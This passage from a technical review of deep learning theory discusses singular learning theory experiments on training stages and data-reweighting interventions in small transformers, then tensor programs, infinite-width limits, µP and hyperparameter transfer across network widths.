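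That claim is testable, but it falls short of explaining sudden changes because it does not predict when SGD will jump or which region it will reach. The plateaus can also be explained without Bayesian theory, since SGD slows down near any critical point, where the gradient is small.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in the training of two networks that nobody can solve on paper. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It had two layers of attention heads, components that let a network draw on earlier tokens. The other was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each sequence it received contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a new random linear rule,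 which it had to infer from the earlier pairs to predict the next output.

They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve lightly and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then searched each stage for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure. LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear regression model:

| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
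|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predictions based on the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads, and better use of earlier text |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | no significant change |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | predictions that ignore the earlier pairs |
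| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | the ability to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | worse inference when inputs are unusually large |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | further loss of robustness to large inputs |
| LR5 | 320,000 to the end | no significant change |

Induction heads let a network continue a repeated phrase. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the current token is "the", a head in the first layer has already marked the earlier "cat" as following "the". An induction head in the second layer uses this to predict "cat" again.

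Fixing the boundaries before interpreting the stages is a good precaution, and training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions, but the boundaries could still match the changes by luck. Hoogland and colleagues chose this architecture because earlier researchers had found induction heads in it, so they knew what to look for. They could also choose among several measures and look for a change anywhere within a wide stage. A useful check would be to count how often randomly placed boundaries match the changes equally well.

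The experiment does not show that the LLC changes first. The language model's predictions were closest to simple two-token statistics around the end of LM1, and the regression model's average squared prediction was lowest slightly after the end of LR1. Hoogland and colleagues did find an early sign of the induction heads, but they used a separate measure of how the heads interact, not the LLC. It showed that the relevant heads were already starting to work together during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably.

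The LLC sometimes falls during training, which is the biggest problem for the Bayesian analogy. It fell in three of the eight stages in which the researchers found a change (LM3, LR3 and LR4). If the loss and λ both fall, region B has lower free energy at every $n$ to leading order, so a Bayesian learner would prefer B from the start rather than switch to it as data accumulate. SLT can explain why the later solution is better, but not why training passed through a worse and more complicated one first. In the regression model, many weights in a late rescaling step went to zero, which stopped other parameters from affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, and describe a full theoretical account as an open problem.

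### What the LLC adds to other curves

Some of these changes would not have shown up in the loss alone. During LR3 and LR4, the regression model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with large inputs, while its LLC fell markedly. Someone tracking the LLC would have known that something was changing, but the researchers had to test the model on unusual inputs and inspect its weights to find out what.

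Curvature measures can also miss changes in degeneracy. For example, the losses $a^2$ and $a^2 + b^4$ have the same second derivatives at zero, so a measure based only on those derivatives cannot distinguish them. Their λ values are 1/2 and 3/4, because moving $b$ away from zero leaves the first loss unchanged but slightly raises the second. Hoogland and colleagues report that curvature statistics did not reveal clear stage boundaries in the regression model, which also supports the LLC in practice.

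This advantage depends on good sampling. A network partway through training is usually not at the minimum the theory requires, and the estimates were stable only when the sampler was pulled strongly enough towards the current weights. A plateau in the curve is therefore best treated as a reason to examine the network more closely.

One number for a whole network cannot show which part changed. George Wang and colleagues extended the method to individual parts and to different kinds of data. To measure one attention head, for instance, you let the sampler change only that head's weights. You can also compute the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code, to see how constrained the head is on that data.

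### From describing training to changing it

A stronger test is to predict what an intervention will do. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) does this with susceptibilities, which Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over the posterior changes when you give some of the data slightly more weight.

For an attention head $C$, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when you perturb only that head's weights. For one token in its context, with loss $\ell$, the susceptibility is

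$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell - L\big)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all data and the covariance runs over samples near the trained solution. To see where the minus sign comes from, suppose you give this token more weight. Samples that do badly on the token then lose posterior weight. If $\phi_C$ also tends to be high in those samples, its average falls, so χ is negative. You can calculate all this from samples of the original network, without retraining it.

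The susceptibilities for every head and token form a matrix, $\chi$, which converts a small change in the data, $dh$, into a change in the averages for the heads, $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. In patterning, you choose the change you want in these averages and use a pseudoinverse of $\chi$ to find the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the 3-million-parameter language model. One direction in the matrix linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction heads. They retrained the model with the most strongly linked tokens at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, training four networks for each setting. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At double and quadruple weight, they formed earlier and more strongly. Networks trained at normal weight usually had one induction head, while those trained at quadruple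 weight often had three.

The method found the relevant tokens without anyone labelling them. But the outcome is not very surprising, because a network is unlikely to learn how to continue repeated phrases if doing so doesn't reduce its training loss. All the changes in weighting also increased the loss on the original data, and some altered how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

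### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment is more informative. Wang and Murfet used transformers that classify sequences of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data contain no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which method it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting gets them right.

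Both methods fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise the LLC of one method more than the other. They added many similar examples and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
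| More sequences that are correct except for two extra closing brackets | 0.004 |
| More sequences with nearly equal counts and mostly closing brackets first | 0.497 |

After the first change, all 100 networks learned to count, and after the second, more of them learned to check nesting. Both methods classify all the added examples correctly, so those examples don't distinguish between them. Wang and Murfet made the prediction before retraining, and the result is the best evidence so far that the LLC can help predict what SGD learns.

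The mechanism matched the theory in only one of the two cases. The first set of examples raised the LLC of the nesting networks and left that of the counting networks almost unchanged, as intended. The second set was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting networks, but it lowered the LLC of all the networks, especially the nesting ones. This still favoured nesting, though not in the way intended. Wang and Murfet think the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

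The results may also have a simpler explanation. A sequence with two extra closing brackets gives a network practice at counting, and one that starts with too many closing brackets gives practice at noticing order. Someone might have guessed both results from these examples without knowing about λ. The experiment shows that LLC measurements can identify useful examples, but not that a difference in LLC caused the networks to learn one method rather than the other.

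### Networks trained on physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested another prediction on a transformer with 15 million parameters. They trained it on 16-by-16 grids in which each square was filled with probability $h$, keeping only grids where filled squares connected the bottom to the top. The network predicted the squares one at a time. During training, $h$ varied between 0.35 and 0.6.

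Hitchcock and colleagues looked at squares that had to be filled for a connection to remain possible. The part of the susceptibility due to these squares was largest when $h$ was small, which suggested that the network learns most about connections from sparse grids. The researchers then retrained the network on data weighted towards either sparse or dense grids and tested it on completing half-finished ones. Networks whose data favoured sparse grids learned to make connected paths faster, and those whose data favoured dense grids learned more slowly.

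They also checked whether measurements that take less computation would have led to the same advice. The ordinary loss and the size of its gradient would not have. Comparing the gradient on each kind of grid with the gradient on the squares that had to be filled ordered the values of $h$ consistently, but the result changed sign twice while the network was learning about connections. So the susceptibility was a clearer guide here, although this simple gradient comparison came fairly close.

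Their second network had about 433,000 parameters and predicted the motion of 64 particles in a box. Early in training, the susceptibility of its attention heads to the total force of collisions was positive, meaning the heads were poorly suited to states with many collisions. It became negative as the error on colliding particles dropped rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so Hitchcock and colleagues found the change only because they measured the attention heads separately. They also had to decide in advance that collisions were worth measuring. They did not systematically test whether different sampler settings would change their results.

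The 15-million-parameter network is the largest in any of these experiments, and the largest whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages had 3 million. Wang and Murfet say that other researchers have estimated LLCs for models with around a billion parameters, but those estimates don't show whether stages or interventions work at that size. The computation required is also an obstacle, since calculating enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components.

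## What do tensor programs say about very wide networks?

SLT replaces SGD with an idealised Bayesian learner. Research on tensor programs instead keeps SGD and idealises the network, by letting its hidden layers become infinitely wide. This simplifies the mathematics because averages over thousands of units barely depend on the random initial weights, just as the average of thousands of dice rolls is almost always close to 3.5.

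A neural network can have different infinite-width limits depending on its parametrisation, the rule for how initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rates change as you add units. The behaviour of very wide networks with different parametrisations can differ after a single training step.

### One training step

Take a network with one input $x$, one output $f$ and $n$ hidden units that apply no nonlinearity. (Here $n$ is the width, not the number of training examples.)

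$$h_i = u_i x, \qquad f = n^{-a}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i h_i$$

The weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the exponent $a$ sets how strongly the network scales down its output. Suppose the training example has $x = 1$ and target $y$, the loss is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, and the error is $\chi = f - y$. One SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$\Delta h_i = -\eta\chi\,n^{-a}v_i, \qquad \Delta f \approx -\eta\chi\,n^{-2a}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(v_i^2 + h_i^2\big) \approx -2\eta\chi\,n^{1-2a}$$

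If the output is 1 too low, the typical changes are:

| $a$ | Learning rate | Hidden unit, $n=100$ | Output, $n=100$ | Hidden unit, $n=10{,}000$ | Output, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | $0.1\sqrt n$ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | $0.1n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With $a = 1/2$ and a fixed learning rate, each hidden unit changes by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, but the size of the output's change does not depend on the width. This is because each $h_i$ changes in proportion to $v_i$, and the output multiplies that change by $v_i$ again, so all $n$ contributions have the same sign. The terms $v_ih_i$ in the initial output have random signs and mostly cancel. A very wide network can therefore learn even though no hidden unit changes noticeably. This is called the lazy regime.

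With $a = 1$ and a learning rate multiplied by $n$, the hidden units and the output both move by a fixed amount. This is the feature-learning regime. The other two rows show scalings to avoid. In one, the output overshoots more as the network gets wider, and in the other the network stops learning.

### Writing training as a program

After many steps in a deep network, it is hard to tell by hand which sums cancel and which add up. Tensor programs make this mechanical. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, define a tensor program as a list of instructions that starts from some random $n\times n$ matrices, some random vectors with $n$ entries and some ordinary numbers. Each instruction creates a new vector or number in one of three ways:

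- Multiply an earlier vector by one of the matrices, or by its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped).
- Apply the same function to every coordinate of one or more earlier vectors.
- Average such a function over all $n$ coordinates, which gives a number.

It is easy to see that a network's predictions fit this format. The gradients fit too, because backpropagation, the usual method for computing them, works backwards through the layers by multiplying by transposes. Training seems harder to express, since no instruction changes a matrix. But an SGD step on one example only adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to each weight matrix. With a learning rate of 1, a hidden matrix after $t$ steps acts on a vector $x$ as

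$$W_t x = W_0 x - \sum_{s<t}\chi_s\,g_s\,\frac{x_s^\top x}{n}$$

Here $x_s$ is the layer's input vector at step $s$, $\chi_s$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, and $g_s$ is $n$ times the gradient of that output with respect to the layer's result. Because the right-hand side contains only the original random matrix, earlier vectors and averages, a whole training run, including the final prediction on a test input, is a single tensor program.

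### The Master Theorem

The Master Theorem says that as $n$ grows, the coordinates of each vector in a tensor program behave like independent draws from a distribution that you can calculate from the instructions. Let $Z^h$ be a random variable with the distribution for the vector $h$. For any vectors $h^1,\dots,h^k$ in the program and any function $\psi$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(h^1_i,\dots,h^k_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\,\psi(Z^{h^1},\dots,Z^{h^k})$$

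with probability 1. Every number in the program, including the network's output, converges to a fixed value too.

To find the distributions, you go through the instructions in order. If an instruction applies a function to a vector, you apply the same function to the vector's $Z$. An average becomes an expected value. In a matrix multiplication $Wx$, where the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$, each coordinate is a sum of many random terms, so you would expect it to be normally distributed with variance $\mathbb{E}[(Z^x)^2]$.

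That expectation can be wrong if $x$ depends on $W$. This happens after the first training step, because backpropagation has already used the transpose $W^\top$. The simplest case is $WW^\top z$. Its $i$-th coordinate contains $z_i$ multiplied by the sum of the squared entries in row $i$ of $W$. At a width of 10,000, the sum has 10,000 terms that average 1/10,000 each, so it is usually within a few per cent of 1. The coordinate is therefore approximately $z_i$ plus normal noise. If $W^\top$ were an unrelated random matrix, only the noise would remain. The Master Theorem's rule for matrix multiplication accounts for this extra $z_i$ term, so the theorem applies to ordinary SGD and not just to a simplified version.

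For the small network above, with $a = 1$ and learning rate $\eta_0n$, the result is very simple. Yang and Hu show that four numbers describe the infinitely wide network. With the single input $x=1$ they come in equal pairs, so two are enough. Start with $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, and at each step set

$$A \leftarrow A - \eta_0\chi B, \qquad B \leftarrow B - \eta_0\chi A, \qquad f = 2AB$$

where both updates use the old values. With $y = 1$ and $\eta_0 = 0.1$, the output goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.363, and you never have to draw any weights. For a small learning rate, each step changes the output by about $-2(A^2+B^2)\,\eta_0\chi$. The factor $2(A^2+B^2)$ starts at 2 and reaches about 2.8 by the time the network fits its target, so the network becomes more responsive as it learns. In the lazy regime, the corresponding factor stays at 2.

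### Gaussian processes and the neural tangent kernel

*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) showed that before training, a very wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Mingard and colleagues used this process as a stand-in for a Bayesian network.

You can calculate how similar two inputs look at each layer. Let $\phi$ be the activation function, and let the weights and offsets have variances $\sigma_w^2/n$ and $\sigma_b^2$. The covariance between the values for $x$ and $x'$ at layer $l$ is

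$$\Sigma^l(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\phi(z')\big] + \sigma_b^2$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are normal with the covariances of layer $l-1$. For example, take ReLU units with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no offsets, and two inputs at right angles to each other. Their correlation is 0 in the first layer, 0.32 in the second and 0.49 in the third. A deep random network of this kind makes different inputs look increasingly alike.

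Researchers had already proved the Gaussian process result for simple architectures, starting with Neal's 1995 observation about networks with one hidden layer. Their argument needs a new random matrix in every layer, so it doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which use the same matrix for every word in a sequence. Tensor programs can reuse a matrix, so Yang could cover recurrent, convolutional and attention-based networks with one theorem. He also tested a recurrent network with 1,000 units on two sentences, and the distribution of its final outputs closely matched the prediction.

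The second paper in the series dealt with training in the lazy regime. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on another:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}$$

In the small network with $a = 1/2$, it converges to $2xx'$. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, with suitable scaling, the NTK of a very wide network hardly depends on the random initial weights and hardly changes during training. Each SGD step on an example $x_t$ then has a simple effect:

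$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) - \eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\chi_t$$

This is a kernel method, in which a fixed measure of similarity between inputs determines how the network generalises from one to another. Yang extended the result to all standard architectures in 2020.

In pretraining, you train a network on one task and then reuse its hidden representations for another, for example by training only a new output layer on them. What this layer learns depends only on how similar the representations of different inputs are. Because the kernel is fixed in the NTK limit, pretraining doesn't change these similarities, so it achieves nothing. But pretraining clearly helps real networks, so the NTK limit leaves out something important.

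### Either features or a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu asked which other limits are possible. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, they consider every parametrisation of the following kind, where $a_l$, $b_l$ and $c$ can be any numbers:

- The network uses the weights $W^l = n^{-a_l}w^l$, and SGD trains $w^l$.
- The entries of $w^l$ start with variance $n^{-2b_l}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta n^{-c}$.

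Some of these parametrisations are equivalent. If you add the same amount to every $a_l$, subtract it from every $b_l$ and subtract twice that amount from $c$, the network computes the same function at every training step.

A parametrisation is stable if the hidden values and the output stay bounded as the width grows. It is trivial if the output stops changing during training. For a network with one hidden layer, the values of the hidden units change by an amount of order $n^{-r}$, with

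$$r = \min(a_2+b_2,\;2a_2+c) + c + 2a_1$$

In the table of single steps, the first row has $a_2 = 1/2$ and zeros for everything else, so $r = 1/2$. The last row has $a_2 = 1$ and $c = -1$, so $r = 0$. The second row also has $r = 0$, but it isn't stable because the output blows up. The third row is trivial.

Yang and Hu's main theorem, the Dynamical Dichotomy, is that a stable, non-trivial parametrisation has exactly one of two infinite-width limits. The network learns features if $r = 0$ and follows a fixed kernel if $r > 0$. No scaling in this family gives a limit in between, such as a kernel with a small correction.

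A network could in principle do both, so this is not true by definition. For example, if you train only the $u_i$ in the small network with $a = 1$, the hidden values change by a fixed amount while the kernel stays constant. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the units apply either tanh or a smooth function that can be as close to ReLU as you like.

In the infinite-width limit, feature learning also requires the network's output to be zero at the start of training. After any fixed number of steps, the trained function does not depend on which random initial weights you drew. Yang and Hu note that this is incompatible with a Bayesian interpretation, because there is no distribution over functions.

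### The maximal update parametrisation

In a deep network, some layers can learn features while others stay fixed. The maximal update parametrisation (µP) is the scaling under which every layer learns as strongly as stability allows. You can derive it from how sums grow with the number of terms. If $n$ terms of size 1 have random signs, their sum has size about $\sqrt n$, but if the signs agree, it has size about $n$. The signs are random at initialisation. A training step moves the weights in line with the signals that pass through them, so the terms these changes add to each sum tend to have the same sign.

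As the hidden units learn, their changes line up with the output weights, so their $n$ contributions to the output add up. The output stays bounded only if each output weight starts with a size of about $1/n$, or a variance of about $1/n^2$. SGD changes each output weight in proportion to the learning rate, and the effects of these $n$ changes also add up, so the learning rate for the output weights must be of order $1/n$.

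**Hidden weights** connect one hidden layer to the next. They start with variance $1/n$, so that $n$ terms with random signs have a sum of order 1. The gradient that reaches a hidden unit is about the size of an output weight, which is $1/n$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each hidden weight by about $\eta/n$, and $n$ aligned changes add up to $\eta$. The learning rate can therefore stay constant as $n$ grows.

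**Input weights.** The number of inputs is fixed, so the initial variance can stay constant. A step changes each input weight by about $\eta/n$, and the combined effect of these changes also shrinks like $1/n$ unless the learning rate $\eta$ grows in proportion to $n$.

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate however small its gradient is. A hidden unit or output then receives $n$ aligned changes of that size, which calls for a learning rate of order $1/n$. For input weights, a constant learning rate is enough. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gives these scalings:

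| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP | SGD learning rate, µP | Adam learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | $n$ | constant |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | constant | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

Suppose you widen the hidden layer of the running example by a factor of 10,000, from 512 units to 5.12 million. Under µP with SGD, you multiply the learning rate of the input weights by 10,000, divide that of the output weights by 10,000, and make the initial output weights 10,000 times smaller. With Adam, you leave the learning rate of the input weights alone and make the same changes to the output layer.

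The standard parametrisation uses the same learning rate for every layer, and its output weights start at a size of about $1/\sqrt n$. In a network with at least two hidden layers, a step with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the hidden values by about $\eta\sqrt n$ and the output by about $\eta n$. To keep the output stable, $\eta$ has to shrink like $1/n$, so the hidden values move by only about $1/\sqrt n$. The standard parametrisation therefore approaches the lazy regime as the network widens.

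Ordinary networks need not be lazy, however. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that a parametrisation only relates networks of different widths. Each entry in the table can be multiplied by any constant, so you can choose constants that make the standard parametrisation and µP identical at a width of 512, for example. They then differ only at other widths.

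### Early experiments

In 2020, Yang and Hu tested their infinite-width limits on two tasks that need good representations. They used linear networks with one hidden layer for both tasks, because they could calculate the limit of these networks exactly.

The first was Word2Vec, an early method for representing each word by a list of numbers. The network learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. Afterwards, it has to solve analogies, such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?", by adding and subtracting the representations. Yang and Hu trained it on two collections of Wikipedia text, text8 (71,291 different words) and the larger fil9 (142,276). The accuracies in per cent were:

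| Text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, µP | Infinite width, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The kernel's score follows from the theory, because its representations stay random and so its answers are random choices from the whole vocabulary. The comparison therefore illustrates the theorem but is not a hard test of it. The finite-width results are more informative, because accuracy rises towards that of the µP limit on both collections as the networks get wider.

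The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network was given one example of each of five characters and then had to classify new drawings of them, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Yang and Hu pretrained it with MAML, a method for finding starting weights from which a few SGD steps are enough to learn a new task. The kernel limit reached 41.68%, while a µP network with only eight hidden units reached 64.54%. The infinitely wide µP network did better still. It also beat the kernel limits of ReLU networks even though its units were linear, so learning features was more useful on this task than having nonlinear units.

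These tasks were small even in 2020. The results show that the µP limit describes a kind of learning that the kernel limit leaves out, but they don't show that the µP limit accurately describes large modern networks.

### Adam, tuning and depth

Yang and Hu proved their theorem for SGD, but researchers train most large networks with Adam or similar optimisers. The earlier tensor programs could not express Adam's updates to hidden weights. Adam's first step essentially uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient matrix. For a batch of several examples, taking signs generally means the update can no longer be written with a few vectors. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, added an instruction that applies a function to each pair of coordinates from two vectors, and proved a new Master Theorem. They found the same choice between learning features and following a kernel, although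 the effect of a training step in the kernel limit is no longer proportional to the error. They also derived µP limits for general architectures, not just plain networks.

*Tensor Programs V* uses µP to tune large networks with less compute. If the hidden values change by the same amount at every width, the best learning rate should be about the same too, so you can find it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale*, report that this works in practice. Hayou proved that the learning rate transfers under µP for linear networks in which only the hidden weights learn. The best learning rate for a given number of steps converges to a positive number as the width grows, provided the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. Under the standard parametrisation, the best learning rate for the first step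 goes to zero.

In the sixth paper, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues study residual networks that are infinitely deep as well as wide. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input. If each block has one layer, the unique best scaling is Depth-µP, which maximises both feature learning and the diversity of features across layers. With this scaling, hyperparameters tuned on shallow networks also worked for deeper ones in their experiments. But every scaling they considered has fundamental limitations when blocks contain more than one layer, as they do in transformers, so there is no comparable recipe for the depth of transformers, where it would be most useful.

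### What the theorems leave out

The theorems fix the number of training steps and then let the width go to infinity, but real training fixes the width and runs for many steps. In the lazy row of the first table, a hidden unit in a network of width 10,000 moves by 0.001 per step. If the error did not shrink, 1,000 steps in the same direction would move it by 1. Yang and Hu mention a toy model in which a large learning rate can take the network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows only with the logarithm of the width. Their theorem still holds, because that time goes to infinity as the width does. They argue that short training is the relevant case, since for a fixed amount of computation it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps. They also say that a more precise Master Theorem could let the number of steps grow with the width.

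The theory also keeps the number of inputs fixed. In the limit, the hidden layer therefore has far more units than there are inputs or examples the network has seen. The running example has only 512 hidden units, compared with 2,352 inputs and 50,000 training images.

Even when the limit is a good approximation, it can be hard to calculate. For general activation functions, the expected values in the µP limit have no closed form. Polynomial activation functions allow exact calculation, but after $t$ steps this requires averaging a polynomial whose degree grows like $2^t$, or about 1,000 after ten steps. Yang and Hu therefore compared exact limits with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 for only a few steps. The predictions were accurate, though less so for quadratic units than for linear ones.

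None of this shows that the trained network will generalise. Its prediction on a test image is a number in the tensor program, so in principle you could calculate test error by running the program on the actual images and labels. But the theorem holds for any labels, including random ones like those Zhang and colleagues used. To explain why true labels give a much lower test error than random ones, you also need to know how the kernel or the learned features use the relationship between images and labels.

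## Do the infinite-width predictions hold for real networks?

If the theory of tensor programs describes the networks people use, the best learning rate under µP should be about the same for narrow and wide networks. You can test this by training networks of several widths at several learning rates and checking which rate gives the lowest loss at each width.

### Tuning a large network on a small one

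*Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses a sum to explain why the right scaling matters. Suppose you add up $n$ random numbers, each 1 or −1, and multiply the total by a constant $c$ to get a result of typical size 1. The total has a typical size of $\sqrt n$, so the best $c$ is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000. If you instead write $c = \alpha/\sqrt n$ and tune $\alpha$, the best value is 1 in both cases. µP rewrites learning rates and initial weights in the same way, so the best values of the remaining constants should not depend on the width.

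The paper's first test used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Under the standard parametrisation, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under µP, the same learning rate was best at widths of 128 and 8,192.

The larger tests used BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words, and GPT-3, a family of language models that predict the next token. For each one, the researchers tuned a small proxy network by random search and copied the settings to the target model without further tuning.

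| Target | Parameters, target | Parameters, proxy | Loss with existing settings | Loss with transferred settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 13 million | 1.995 | 1.970 |
| BERT-large | 350 million | 13 million | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40 million | 2.03 | 1.98 |

Tuning for both BERT models together took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. For GPT-3, tuning took 7% of the computation needed to train the target model. When the researchers instead copied settings from the small BERT proxy under the standard parametrisation, training diverged.

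The GPT-3 comparison is less well controlled. The baseline encoded token positions differently by mistake, and the µP model used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because training had been unstable. The µP model did about as well overall as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, but these differences may explain some of the gain. It did worse than the baseline on LAMBADA, one of the language tests, when the prompt included several examples.

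Regularisation settings such as dropout and weight decay do not transfer, because how much regularisation a network needs depends on the amount of data as well as on the network's size. The proxy must also be large enough. In tests on small language models, transfer generally worked if the proxy had a width of at least 256 and trained for at least 5,000 steps.

µP spread quickly. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, cite several language models whose published recipes used variants of it, and say that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that model did too.

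### Do networks of different widths agree?

If wide networks are close to an infinite-width limit, they should have similar losses and make similar predictions on individual examples, as well as sharing a best learning rate. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this under µP in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They could not calculate the limit for such networks, so they used the widest network they had trained in its place.

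| Data | Width at which loss curves nearly agree | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes, with heavy augmentation |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | about 4,000 | one pass |

These widths are realistic, since the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288. The networks also gave similar scores to individual test examples. Their hidden representations and the transformers' attention patterns converged too.

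On harder tasks, narrow networks eventually do worse than wide ones, and the narrower the network, the earlier this happens. Part of the difference comes from the random initial weights, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes that part. But Vyas and colleagues found that even with averaging, a large group of narrow networks did worse than one wide network.

They suggest an explanation based on networks in the lazy regime. If the kernel is fixed and there is plenty of data, the loss after training time $t$ is

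$$L(t) = \sum_k c_k^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}$$

where $c_k^2$ is the share of the task that lies in direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the speed at which the network learns that direction. The speeds hardly depend on width, but a narrow network has more of the task in slow directions. For example, suppose there are two directions with speeds 1 and 0.1, and the slow one contains 10% of the task for a wide network and 20% for a narrow one. At time 5, both networks have almost finished learning the fast direction, and the narrow network's loss is twice as high (0.074 compared with 0.037). Kernels from trained convolutional networks showed a similar pattern.

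Agreement is worse when networks see the same examples many times. On 200,000 images, test performance converged as networks got wider, but training loss did not, even at the largest widths. On 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, test performance also differed considerably between widths, and some groups of narrow networks beat groups of wider ones.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that infinitely wide networks that learn features are good models for studying real ones. Simon and colleagues call a similar idea the Discretization Hypothesis, according to which real networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. The most direct evidence against this hypothesis would be a difference between widths that stays the same however wide the networks become. The training losses on repeated data seem to show such a difference, but they are so close to zero that the researchers had to compare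 them on a logarithmic scale, and wider networks might still converge. The results with wrong labels are more worrying for a theory of generalisation, because such a theory has to explain how networks memorise wrong labels.

### Other parametrisations transfer too

*Tensor Programs V* also argues that µP should be the only parametrisation that allows hyperparameters to transfer across widths. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, however, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that hyperparameters transferred under all four parametrisations they tested, once each type of layer had its own scaling rule for the learning rate. They trained tens of thousands of transformers using three optimisers, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters.

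Adam worked best with the standard parametrisation, using a constant learning rate for the input weights and a rate proportional to $1/n$ for all other layers, where $n$ is the width. µP prescribes the same learning rates and differs in scaling only in the initial size of the output weights, which is about $1/n$ under µP and about $1/\sqrt n$ under the standard parametrisation.

Yang and Hu argue that output weights of size $1/\sqrt n$ should rule out feature learning, because changes in the hidden units that align with those weights would move the output by about $\sqrt n$. If the changes have random signs relative to the weights, their contributions mostly cancel and the output moves by only about 1. The case for µP over the standard parametrisation therefore depends on how much alignment develops during training.

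Everett and colleagues measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means random signs and 1 means full alignment. Under the standard parametrisation, alignment in the output layer changed a great deal during training and peaked between 0.7 and 0.8. But their measure combines several kinds of alignment, so it does not isolate the one that matters for Yang and Hu's argument.

This is consistent with Yang and Hu's theorem, which describes a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity. Between widths of 128 and 16,384, $\sqrt n$ grows only by a factor of about 11, and partial alignment makes the effect even smaller. So the experiments support µP's learning rates for Adam, but suggest that µP's smaller initial output weights are unnecessary at these widths.

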